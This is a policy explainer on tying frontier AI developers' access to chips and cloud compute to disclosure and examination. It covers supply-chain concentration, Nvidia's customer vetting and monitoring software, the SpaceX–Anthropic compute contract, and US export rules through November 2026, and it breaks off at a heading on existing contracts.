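# Making access to chips and cloud computing conditional on disclosure and examination of frontier AI developers

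## What would it mean to make compute conditional, and why start with the suppliers?

The most advanced AI models need very large amounts of computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips in data centres. A few companies sell those chips or rent out time on them. Access to compute becomes conditional when these suppliers serve a developer only if it meets requirements beyond payment.

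Suppose a developer wants to rent 100,000 chips for three months to train its next model, and a cloud company has them available at a price the developer can pay. Before signing, the cloud company asks for the developer's accounts, the results of its safety tests, and a date when outside examiners can visit, read internal records and question staff. The cloud company won't rent it the chips if it refuses, and can end the contract if it agrees but later shuts the examiners out.

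The case leaves open whether other cloud companies would ask for the same things and whether the developer could buy the chips outright. It also leaves open whether the cloud company is asking on its own initiative, by agreement with its rivals, or because a law requires it. Much depends on which companies sell chips and cloud computing, and to whom.

### The supply chain in late 2026

A designer draws up the chip and a manufacturer makes it. A server maker builds it into a machine with memory and networking, a data-centre owner houses and powers the machine, and a cloud supplier rents it to the developer. One company can fill several of these roles, and the largest companies do.

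Few companies design top-end AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much compute exists and who holds it, tracks the flagship products of six: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Nvidia is the largest, and reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% on the year before. Revenue is only a rough guide to Nvidia's market power, because Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from its own chips, called TPUs. So nearly a fifth of the total is on chips that Google both designed and owns, and a condition set by Nvidia would not apply to them.

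Manufacturing is even more concentrated. Nvidia and AMD send their designs to contract manufacturers (foundries), mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC). TSMC had 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to the analyst firm TrendForce (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung came next with 5.9%, and China's SMIC had 5.4% (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Another analyst firm, Counterpoint, put TSMC's share at 75% in the third quarter (Lahiri, *What Is Going On with Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*, 2026). Both firms count chips for phones and laptops along with AI chips, so neither percentage is TSMC's share of AI chips alone.

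Server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro get less attention, but they complicate any condition attached to chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that a chip company's immediate customer can be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips. To hold a developer to a condition, a chip designer might therefore have to pass it through an assembler and then a cloud company.

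Ownership of the data centre can be just as complicated. Some of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to a technology company may belong partly to the firm that developed the site or to outside investors, often through a joint venture. Epoch cites some of the data centres of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Hyperion, a site that Meta is planning. Even a technology company that owns everything may have pledged the cluster to lenders as collateral.

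Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received 61% of the $168 billion spent worldwide on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) had 3% and CoreWeave 2%. These shares cover every kind of cloud service. *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (TelecomTV, 2026) reports from the same data that AI accounts for only about a third of the total.

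Ownership of AI chips is a better measure here. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Companies of this size are called hyperscalers. Meta was the only one of the five without a cloud division when Epoch compiled its ownership data, and it used its chips itself. Neoclouds are smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Nscale are among the fastest-growing. Microsoft also rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers.

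The hyperscalers are also Nvidia's main customers. They bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the quarter to October, about 56% of the total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The rest went to AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has told investors several times that its top four or five customers bring in around half of its data-centre revenue, so this part of the supply chain has few large buyers as well as few sellers.

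Many of these companies also hold stakes in one another. Microsoft is one of the largest investors in OpenAI, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all put significant money into Anthropic, as *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* in Issues in Science and Technology describes. Nvidia has invested in both CoreWeave and OpenAI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon each design chips, run a cloud and offer AI models of their own. A supplier that sets conditions for a developer may therefore be the developer's shareholder, competitor or both.

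### Developers that rent and developers that own

Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, get their compute in different ways. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them were using at the end of 2025. It gives the amounts in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak computing speed.

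| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median estimate, H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Whose hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly its parent company's, with some rented |
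| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its parent company's |

The intervals are wide, especially for Google DeepMind and Meta, because outsiders can only guess how a parent company divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. It is much more certain which developers rent their chips and which own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

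A developer that rents compute needs its supplier's consent for as long as the contract runs, while one that owns its chips needs consent only when it buys more. Frontier developers buy more often. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at roughly $50 billion, three times its 2025 budget. At that rate, a developer that stopped adding chips would quickly fall behind.

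Google DeepMind is a harder case because its compute supplier is part of the same company, so there is no contract with an outside supplier to which a condition could be attached. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI company should not escape oversight by classing its compute as internal use, and it counts a company that supplies only itself as a compute provider.

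The categories are not fixed either. Anthropic was planning to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026, which would make it partly an owner. SpaceX built its data centres for its own models but now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. Synergy lists Anthropic as a seller of cloud services, with 2% of the market, although Anthropic runs mostly on other companies' machines.

### Why compute, and why its suppliers

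AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and people can change employer, so no one can block a developer's access to them. Chips are physical objects in large buildings that draw hundreds of megawatts of power, and someone has to deliver them or switch them on.

A supplier's power to withhold compute depends on whether it sells chips or rents out access to them. Egan and Heim (2023) note in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that an exporter cannot recall a chip or control its use after the sale, whereas a cloud company can see how much compute each customer is using and can restrict or cut off access at any time. The same difference applies within one country, where a chip supplier's leverage over a customer comes from being able to withhold the next shipment.

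The amount of compute that frontier training needs also keeps the number of affected customers small. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that training compute had grown 55-million-fold between 2010 and when they wrote. Heim and colleagues reason that a rule for very large users of compute would exempt nearly everyone else, since only frontier companies run workloads of that size. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, though OpenAI and Anthropic are adding capacity faster than the world as a whole.

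Heim and colleagues argue that if governments question only the developers, oversight of AI rests largely on what developers choose to report, and developers have growing incentives to obscure the results. A supplier is a separate party with its own records. Governments already use private companies in this way. For example, airlines must check passengers' identities and deny boarding in certain cases, and banks must keep records and act against illicit flows of money. Egan and Heim recount that Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, applied this idea to chips in 2023, when he proposed that the United States reserve its most advanced chips for buyers who agree to minimum standards.

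### Five levels of condition

A supplier can ask a developer for very little or a great deal, and using one word for the whole range causes much confusion. It helps to distinguish five levels.

1. Identify the customer. The supplier establishes that the customer is a real company and finds out who stands behind it. Banks call this know-your-customer, or KYC, and in its stricter forms it extends to what the customer does. In the opening case the cloud company would do this before any talk of accounts or examiners.

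2. Record its usage. The supplier keeps a log of how many chips the customer ran and for how long. Egan and Heim observe that cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into a total number of operations. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. If each of the 100,000 chips in the example performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, ninety days of training come to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

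3. Require disclosure. The developer hands over information about itself, such as its accounts and the results of its safety tests, and the supplier takes it as given. A developer that left out a failed test would meet this condition as easily as an honest one.

4. Require examination. Someone outside the developer gets access to its records, staff or systems and checks. An examiner might compare the accounts with bank statements, or run a safety test again and see whether the result holds. The supplier need not do this itself and could accept the report of an independent body.

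5. Admit or expel. The supplier makes access depend on the outcome, both at the start and for as long as the developer remains a customer. Where companies must meet set conditions, and go on meeting them, to use a shared service or market, the arrangement is an admission system.

The higher levels depend on the lower ones. Expelling a customer has little effect if the supplier cannot recognise it when it returns under another name. But a supplier can also skip levels, for instance by refusing a customer based on its identity alone. The roles that Heim and colleagues assign to compute providers include record keeping, verification and enforcement, which overlap with these levels. Their verification mainly covers who the customer is and what it runs on the supplier's machines. Disclosure and examination need separate levels because a developer's finances and most of its safety practices fall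 outside those checks.

### Who sets the condition

Any of the five levels can come from one supplier, from several acting together, or from the law. In the opening case, the cloud company's request would look the same on paper in all three situations, but the developer's position would be quite different in each.

If one cloud company sets the condition alone, it is a commercial term that the developer can accept, negotiate or avoid by switching to a competitor. The developer's ability to negotiate or switch depends on whether a competitor has 100,000 chips available.

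If the main suppliers agree on the condition, the developer faces the same demand from each of them. The suppliers might write matching terms into their contracts, or they might set up a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. A supervised SRO does so under a government agency. Agreement among suppliers also raises issues under competition law, where an agreement among companies not to deal with another company is called a group boycott. Even sharing information about customers raises competition issues, and Egan and Heim recommended that the US government publish guidance on how cloud companies could share it under antitrust law.

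If a law sets the condition, suppliers must impose it, and a developer can avoid it only by going to a supplier beyond the law's reach. But a law could also leave suppliers much less freedom to turn customers away. A proposal published in Issues in Science and Technology calls for neutrality rules that would require cloud companies to serve all customers on reasonable terms and without discrimination, much as older rules bound railways and telephone lines. It would also require cloud companies to verify who their customers are.

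## What conditions do suppliers already set?

Suppliers already attach conditions to compute, but most of these conditions protect the supplier's revenue, its systems or its compliance with export law. Nvidia asks cloud companies who their customers are and checks where its chips are, mainly to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. SpaceX's agreement to rent chips to Anthropic may go further, since Elon Musk claims that SpaceX can take the chips back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity.

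### Ordinary cloud contracts

Large cloud companies publish standard terms that most customers accept when they open an account. The terms typically forbid illegal activity, spam and attacks on other computers. They let the supplier investigate a suspected violation and suspend the account. A customer that stops paying can also lose access. A developer could meet all of these conditions and still train a dangerous model.

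Frontier developers negotiate their own contracts, which can be harder for the supplier to end. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), citing the trade publication Data Center Dynamics' reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly can't be cancelled unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. Anthropic must also pay for capacity it doesn't use.

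Terms like these give the supplier steady income and the developer steady supply, but they leave little room for new conditions. If Amazon wanted to see Anthropic's safety tests halfway through such a contract, it would need Anthropic's consent, unless the contract already gave it that right. A supplier has the most bargaining power before it signs, or when the developer comes back for more chips.

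Suppliers already ask for things other than rent when they agree to provide computing. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to provide computing capacity to Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, and in a parallel agreement obtained an option to buy the company for $60 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Google has to know Anthropic's revenue to apply such a target, so the arrangement involves some financial disclosure. However, the condition applies to funding, and Google would not necessarily withhold chips if Anthropic missed the target.

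Lenders also have influence, because many data centres depend on borrowed money. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of Anthropic's revised prospectus, puts the company's total commitments at about $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of that is in arrangements that one side can still terminate or that depend on unmet conditions, such as the supplier securing financing, facilities or regulatory approval. Nscale, one of the neoclouds involved, has promised only its best efforts to obtain the financing.

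A lender to a data centre has good reason to ask who will rent the chips, since the rent repays the loan. But the lender mainly needs to know whether the tenant can pay, so a developer with strong revenue and poor safety practices could look like an excellent tenant.

### What SpaceX and Anthropic agreed

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 Nvidia chips in its Colossus and Colossus II data-centre clusters. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came into service. After the first three months, either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic would keep ownership of its models and data. SpaceX disclosed these terms in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sold shares to the public.

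The original filing of 20 May, quoted by Willison (2026), had the 90-day right without the three-month period. On 28 May, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Musk described the deal on X as "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk may have meant the terms that SpaceX filed four days later. Taken literally, though, his version would keep the agreement running for at least 270 days.

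Musk also wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term and that "we might need it back" if compute became very scarce. The filing gives a similar reason, that SpaceX can move the capacity to its own projects if it needs to. SpaceX trains Grok, which competes with Anthropic's Claude. The documented purpose of the exit right is therefore commercial.

The deal has grown since then. In its October prospectus, Anthropic put the maximum cost at $120.5 billion through 2029. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that neither company can now cancel the agreements during their initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. Either company can then give 90 days' notice, so the earliest exits would be roughly between April and June 2027.

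### The claimed right to reclaim compute

Musk has also claimed publicly that SpaceX can reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. This claim is separate from the notice right, and the two companies have not jointly confirmed the wording of any such clause. SpaceX's June filing summarizes the agreement's hardware, price, duration, data ownership and notice right, but does not mention harm. Accounts of Anthropic's prospectus in Infobae and IBTimes UK also mention the notice right but no harm clause.

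A summary can omit a clause, so only the full text would show whether the contract contains one. In May, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreement, since companies generally have to file a contract on which their business substantially depends. SpaceX based its case for not filing on the 90-day exit, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

If the clause exists, much depends on who decides that harm has occurred. SpaceX might decide alone, or it might have to convince a court, an arbitrator or an agreed panel of experts. Musk would be poorly placed to judge neutrally, because his company competes with Anthropic and in February 2026 he publicly called Claude's output "misanthropic and evil". A court would be more independent but would probably take months, and it would have to define "harms humanity". For example, it might have to decide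 whether a cyberattack by a criminal who used Claude counts, or only one that Claude carried out without instructions.

The 90-day right avoids these problems because the filed terms don't require either company to give a reason. After the initial periods end, SpaceX could tell Anthropic that it will give notice unless it sees the results of certain safety tests. SpaceX would not have to prove a breach. A harm clause would add to this power mainly if it let SpaceX act during the initial periods or in less than 90 days.

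The pressure from the threat would depend on how quickly Anthropic could replace the chips. Of the compute contracts that Anthropic names, only SpaceX's allow either side to end them on 90 days' notice, and Cape Fear Advisors points out that they could end before the replacement capacity arrives. Anthropic has agreed to take up to two gigawatts of AMD-based capacity, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027. It has also leased about 401 megawatts from TeraWulf, a data-centre company, for delivery from late 2027. If SpaceX gave notice in January, Anthropic might have to run for months with less compute than planned.

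Both companies have this right, however, and if Anthropic left, SpaceX would lose a very large customer. According to Infobae, Musk wrote in November that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite to happen. Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice from either company.

SpaceX's other large compute contract, with Google, also lets the customer end the deal. Google agreed in June to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips from October 2026. If SpaceX missed its 30 September delivery deadline by more than a month, Google could terminate the contract or take fewer chips for a lower fee. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after the end of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors describes these terms in detail. The conditions concern delivery rather than how Google develops AI.

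### Nvidia's checks on cloud companies

Nvidia's conditions often apply to developers through cloud companies. They became much stricter during 2026, mostly because the US government wanted to stop Chinese companies from obtaining or renting advanced chips.

*Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July Nvidia more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips and introduced tougher vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) relays a report that cloud companies must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

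Nvidia then set a limit on whom cloud companies could serve. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had verbally told foreign cloud companies that at least 51% of their business had to come from outside China. CNBC instead reported, according to Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, that Nvidia would not sell to companies that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese customers.

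The two versions of the rule could give different results. A cloud company that rents 60% of its chips to Chinese customers at low prices, but earns most of its revenue from other customers, would pass a test based on revenue and fail one based on chips. A company that has only heard the rule over the phone would have trouble knowing which version applies, or showing later that it complied.

After the US government restricted remote access by Chinese companies in November, some sellers told neoclouds to drop all Chinese customers if they wanted to keep buying Nvidia chips. The new rule requires a licence only above a certain amount of computing capacity. Singh attributes the warning to companies that sell Nvidia's chips, so it may not reflect an instruction from Nvidia itself. It shows how a condition can become stricter as it moves down the supply chain, because a seller that risks losing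 its own supply has little reason to test the limit.

#### Customer lists

At the end of November, The Information reported that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to disclose their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays the report and adds that Nvidia can reclaim chips if the data centre meant to house them falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement, so the claim depends on The Information's reporting.

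If the report is right, Nvidia could learn how many chips a developer rents across several neoclouds, which no single neocloud knows. A developer might rent 20,000 chips from each of five neoclouds, and each would see a medium-sized customer. With all five lists, Nvidia could see that one company had rented 100,000 chips, provided the developer used the same name each time. The lists would not show what the developer was training or how it tested its models.

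Demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, so a neocloud that refused a request for its customer list could lose chips to a competitor.

#### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia publicly confirmed a third set of checks on 30 November, when it announced that neoclouds outside the United States must install Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring chips in data centres. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a small program on each server reads data about the chips without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the software also uses cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration.

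The software began as a management tool. When NVIDIA (2026) introduced the generally available version in May, the company emphasised visibility and optimisation across large numbers of chips. Customers could choose whether to install it. Jacobs argued in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made it a weak tool against smuggling, because an operator with something to hide could decline to install it. The new requirement removes that choice for non-US neoclouds.

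Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about a third of the number SpaceX agreed to rent to Anthropic in May. Nvidia has given no timetable for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has not disclosed any penalties for cloud companies that fail to comply.

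Fleet Intelligence cannot switch chips off. If Nvidia found a cluster in the wrong country, it could report the owner to the US government or refuse the next order, but the chips would keep running. The software also shows where a chip is but not who is using it. A neocloud in Malaysia could pass every location check while renting all its chips to a company in another country, which helps explain why Nvidia would want customer lists as well.

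### How far up the five levels these conditions go

Each arrangement covers only some of the five levels, and several skip the middle ones.

| Arrangement | Levels reached | What the supplier can act on |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cloud terms | Identify, record usage, expel | Non-payment, illegal use, threats to its systems |
| Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Expel, in limited cases | A serious breach that Anthropic fails to correct |
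| SpaceX–Anthropic, filed terms | Expel | Anything, with 90 days' notice after the initial periods |
| Nvidia's white list and limit on Chinese business | Identify, admit or expel | Who the buyer is and whom it serves |
| Nvidia's customer lists, as reported | Disclosure by the cloud company | Who rents the chips and how many they need |
| Fleet Intelligence and site visits | Record usage, examination of the cloud company | Where the chips are and whether they are genuine |

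As far as the public record shows, none of these arrangements requires a developer to provide safety evidence to get compute. The clause Musk describes comes closest, but it would apply only after an AI had done harm. Anthropic would not have to show SpaceX any test results beforehand, and SpaceX would have no right to send in an examiner.

Nvidia already uses disclosure, monitoring and inspection together, but it examines cloud companies and their hardware, not AI developers. It could in principle ask about safety tests through the same chain of companies it now uses to ask about Chinese customers. A neocloud would pass the question to the developer that rents its chips, and the developer might send back a 200-page report on its latest model. Nvidia's inspectors can check whether a chip is in the right building, but judging that report would take very different expertise.

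## What have governments made suppliers check?

Governments have made suppliers find out who their customers are, who owns them and, in some cases, how much compute they rent. No major government appears to have made a supplier check how safely a customer develops AI. Some proposals from 2023 moved toward requiring such checks, but the US measures that followed dealt mostly with foreign customers. The most detailed of them took effect in November 2026 and is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad.

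### How the idea developed

One of the earliest proposals came from a supplier. In its May 2023 paper *Governing AI*, Microsoft suggested that governments license highly capable AI models and the data centres where developers build and run them. Developers would have to use a licensed data centre. Microsoft also wanted to extend banks' know-your-customer duty to AI under the label KY3C, for knowing one's cloud, customers and content.

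This would have made access to compute conditional by law, since a licensed data centre would presumably risk its own licence by serving an unlicensed model. But Microsoft had a commercial interest in the design, because it could afford to license its data centres more easily than a small neocloud could.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, suggested in a 2023 submission that the more compute a company wants, the more review it should face. For example, a company that wanted 1,000 chips might only have to identify itself, while one that wanted 100,000 might have to explain how it would test its model. A reviewer could ask again each time a developer requested more compute.

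Later in 2023, Egan and Heim worked out the customer checks in more detail. Their know-your-customer (KYC) scheme would apply above a compute threshold set to cover frontier training but exempt most customers. The US government would set the threshold with industry and adjust it over time. Cloud companies would identify customers above it, keep records on them and report those that matched a high-risk profile to the government. The companies could also suspend access, which would give the government a way to act on a report before a training run finished.

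The scheme mostly covers identity and usage, the two lowest of the five levels. A government could make poor safety practices part of the high-risk profile, but a cloud company would then need a way to find out about them.

Belfield (2025) links compute more directly to safety in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI*. He proposes "compute-indexed" regulation, in which a developer's duties depend on how much compute it uses. Next steps could include risk assessments, approval before training and usage reports from data centres. He also proposes an agreement under which a country could import advanced chips only if its regulation of frontier AI was certified. A chip supplier would then have to check only whether the buyer's country had certification, and regulators would have the harder job of judging developers.

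### The 2023 executive order and the rule on cloud customers

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 brought compute thresholds into US policy. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing models with more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute to report information including safety test results. Companies also had to report the location and computing power of large clusters. The initial threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. That is roughly 100,000 H100 chips at the 16-bit precision common in training, about as many as the developer in the opening case wanted to rent.

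These were separate duties to the government. A cloud company had to report its cluster, but it didn't have to ask whether the developer renting it had reported any test results, and it could keep serving a developer that hadn't.

The order called for more from cloud companies when the customer was foreign. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under which US cloud companies would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and of the accounts' ultimate owners, and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the cloud company would have to tell the department. The department could also restrict or prohibit accounts held by particular foreign customers or in particular countries.

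President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had not finalised the cloud rule by then and appears not to have done so since. The department may still have a basis for the identity checks, because they come from an order Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting US servers anonymously. The reports on AI training came from Biden's order, so they lost that basis when Trump revoked it.

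### California's computing-cluster duties

SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, would also have applied to domestic customers. It used the same cluster threshold as Biden's order. Operators of such clusters would have had duties whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, which generally meant one that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train.

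The operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the compute for, and assess whether it intended to train a covered model. The operator would also have had to keep access records and be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was running on the operator's machines. In terms of the five levels, the bill covered identity and usage and would have given the supplier the technical means to expel a customer.

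California's SB 1047 would not have required suppliers to assess developers' safety. Developers would have had to write safety plans and undergo audits, and the state attorney general would have enforced those duties. A supplier could have met all of its own duties without reading a developer's plan. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models.

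The following year he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish information about their safety practices but drops the duties on suppliers of computing clusters.

### From selling chips to renting them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, started with physical chips. In October 2023 it stated that advanced chips could not go to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this wording did not expressly cover a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, for example. Demand for chips then rose in countries near China, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers remotely.

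According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the cloud company did not send the user any hardware, software or technology.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. According to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025), the government would have reviewed applications based on the destination, the end user, the amount of compute and the security requirements the recipient had agreed to. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

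In guidance published the same month, BIS instead told suppliers to treat it as a red flag if a cloud company would use their chips to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). BIS was concerned that the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A red flag obliges a supplier to investigate further but does not by itself stop the sale.

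### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) replaced this patchwork with a binding rule on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, though the public can still comment. Following an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", but the chips it refers to are ordinary AI chips.

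#### Which data centres and customers it covers

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

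Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers from elsewhere if they train models for a company in one of these countries or provide models to it. For example, a data centre could fall under the rule if a Japanese start-up with no Chinese owners used it to train a model for a Chinese client.

The new control applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. Chips in a US data centre have not been exported, so the control does not by its terms stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia, as the National Law Review points out. The unfinished 2024 rule would at least have made the US cloud company identify that customer.

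#### How much compute it takes

A significant amount means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes, and the threshold applies to the combined TPP of all the chips the companies can access. The National Law Review estimates that 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or four racks of its GB300 systems would exceed the threshold.

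The US government has used very different thresholds for different purposes. The comparison below converts each one into H100s, using 16-bit speed.

| Measure | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Computing clusters in Biden's 2023 order | 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, yearly allowance per customer without a licence | 26,900,000 TPP | 1,700 |
| November 2026 rule | 12,000,000 TPP | 758 |

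With its new threshold, BIS is restricting much more than frontier training. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier example, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The low threshold also makes it harder for a Chinese developer to assemble a large cluster by renting small amounts from many data centres, although the developer could still try to stay below the limit at each one.

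The rule counts chips in linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A cloud company could not avoid the rule by splitting a customer's 800 H100s evenly between two buildings if it ran them as a single pool.

#### What suppliers must find out

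A server maker that wants to sell 5,000 chips to a data centre in Japan, for example, must get information from the data centre about its checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The server maker must be able to give that information to BIS. It must also tell the data centre that it will need authorisation if it later starts providing restricted access, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

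If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, BIS presumes that the server maker knows about a prohibited use. The server maker must then resolve the doubt before making the sale. This gives the data centre a strong incentive to answer, because it has to provide enough information to get its chips, and the government doesn't have to prove that the data centre serves a Chinese company.

A law could apply the same presumption to safety, for instance by barring suppliers from serving a developer that refuses to share its test results. But ownership is easier for a supplier to check than safety. A server maker can check a shareholder register against a list of countries, whereas two competent examiners could disagree about the same safety tests.

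#### An older rule with a new reading

BIS also reinterpreted the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China. It now says the control always covered a data centre whose exclusive or primary remote user was such an entity, and it defines primary as more than 50% of the total compute. BIS says suppliers that read the control more narrowly should report their own violations. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

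The two controls cover different cases. A data centre that rents 1,000 of its 10,000 H100s to one Chinese company is well below 50% but above the new threshold. A data centre that rents 400 of its 600 H100s to the same company is below the threshold but above 50%. The limit on Chinese business that Nvidia reportedly set for cloud companies resembles the 50% test, though it came before BIS published this reading.

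#### Licences

BIS reviews licence applications under the new data-centre control case by case, and the usual licence exceptions are not available. The data centre, as well as the chip seller, may have to apply. If the data centre starts providing restricted access after the chips arrive, its owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, needs authorisation.

Compute used only for commercial recommender systems is exempt. These systems rank or suggest products and content, for example for online shops and social media companies, and BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. Anyone relying on the exemption must file a report with BIS.

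Separately, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who rents them, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the TPP. Holland & Knight also includes the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved entities, but the official summary names only the other five countries.

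#### When existing contracts must comply

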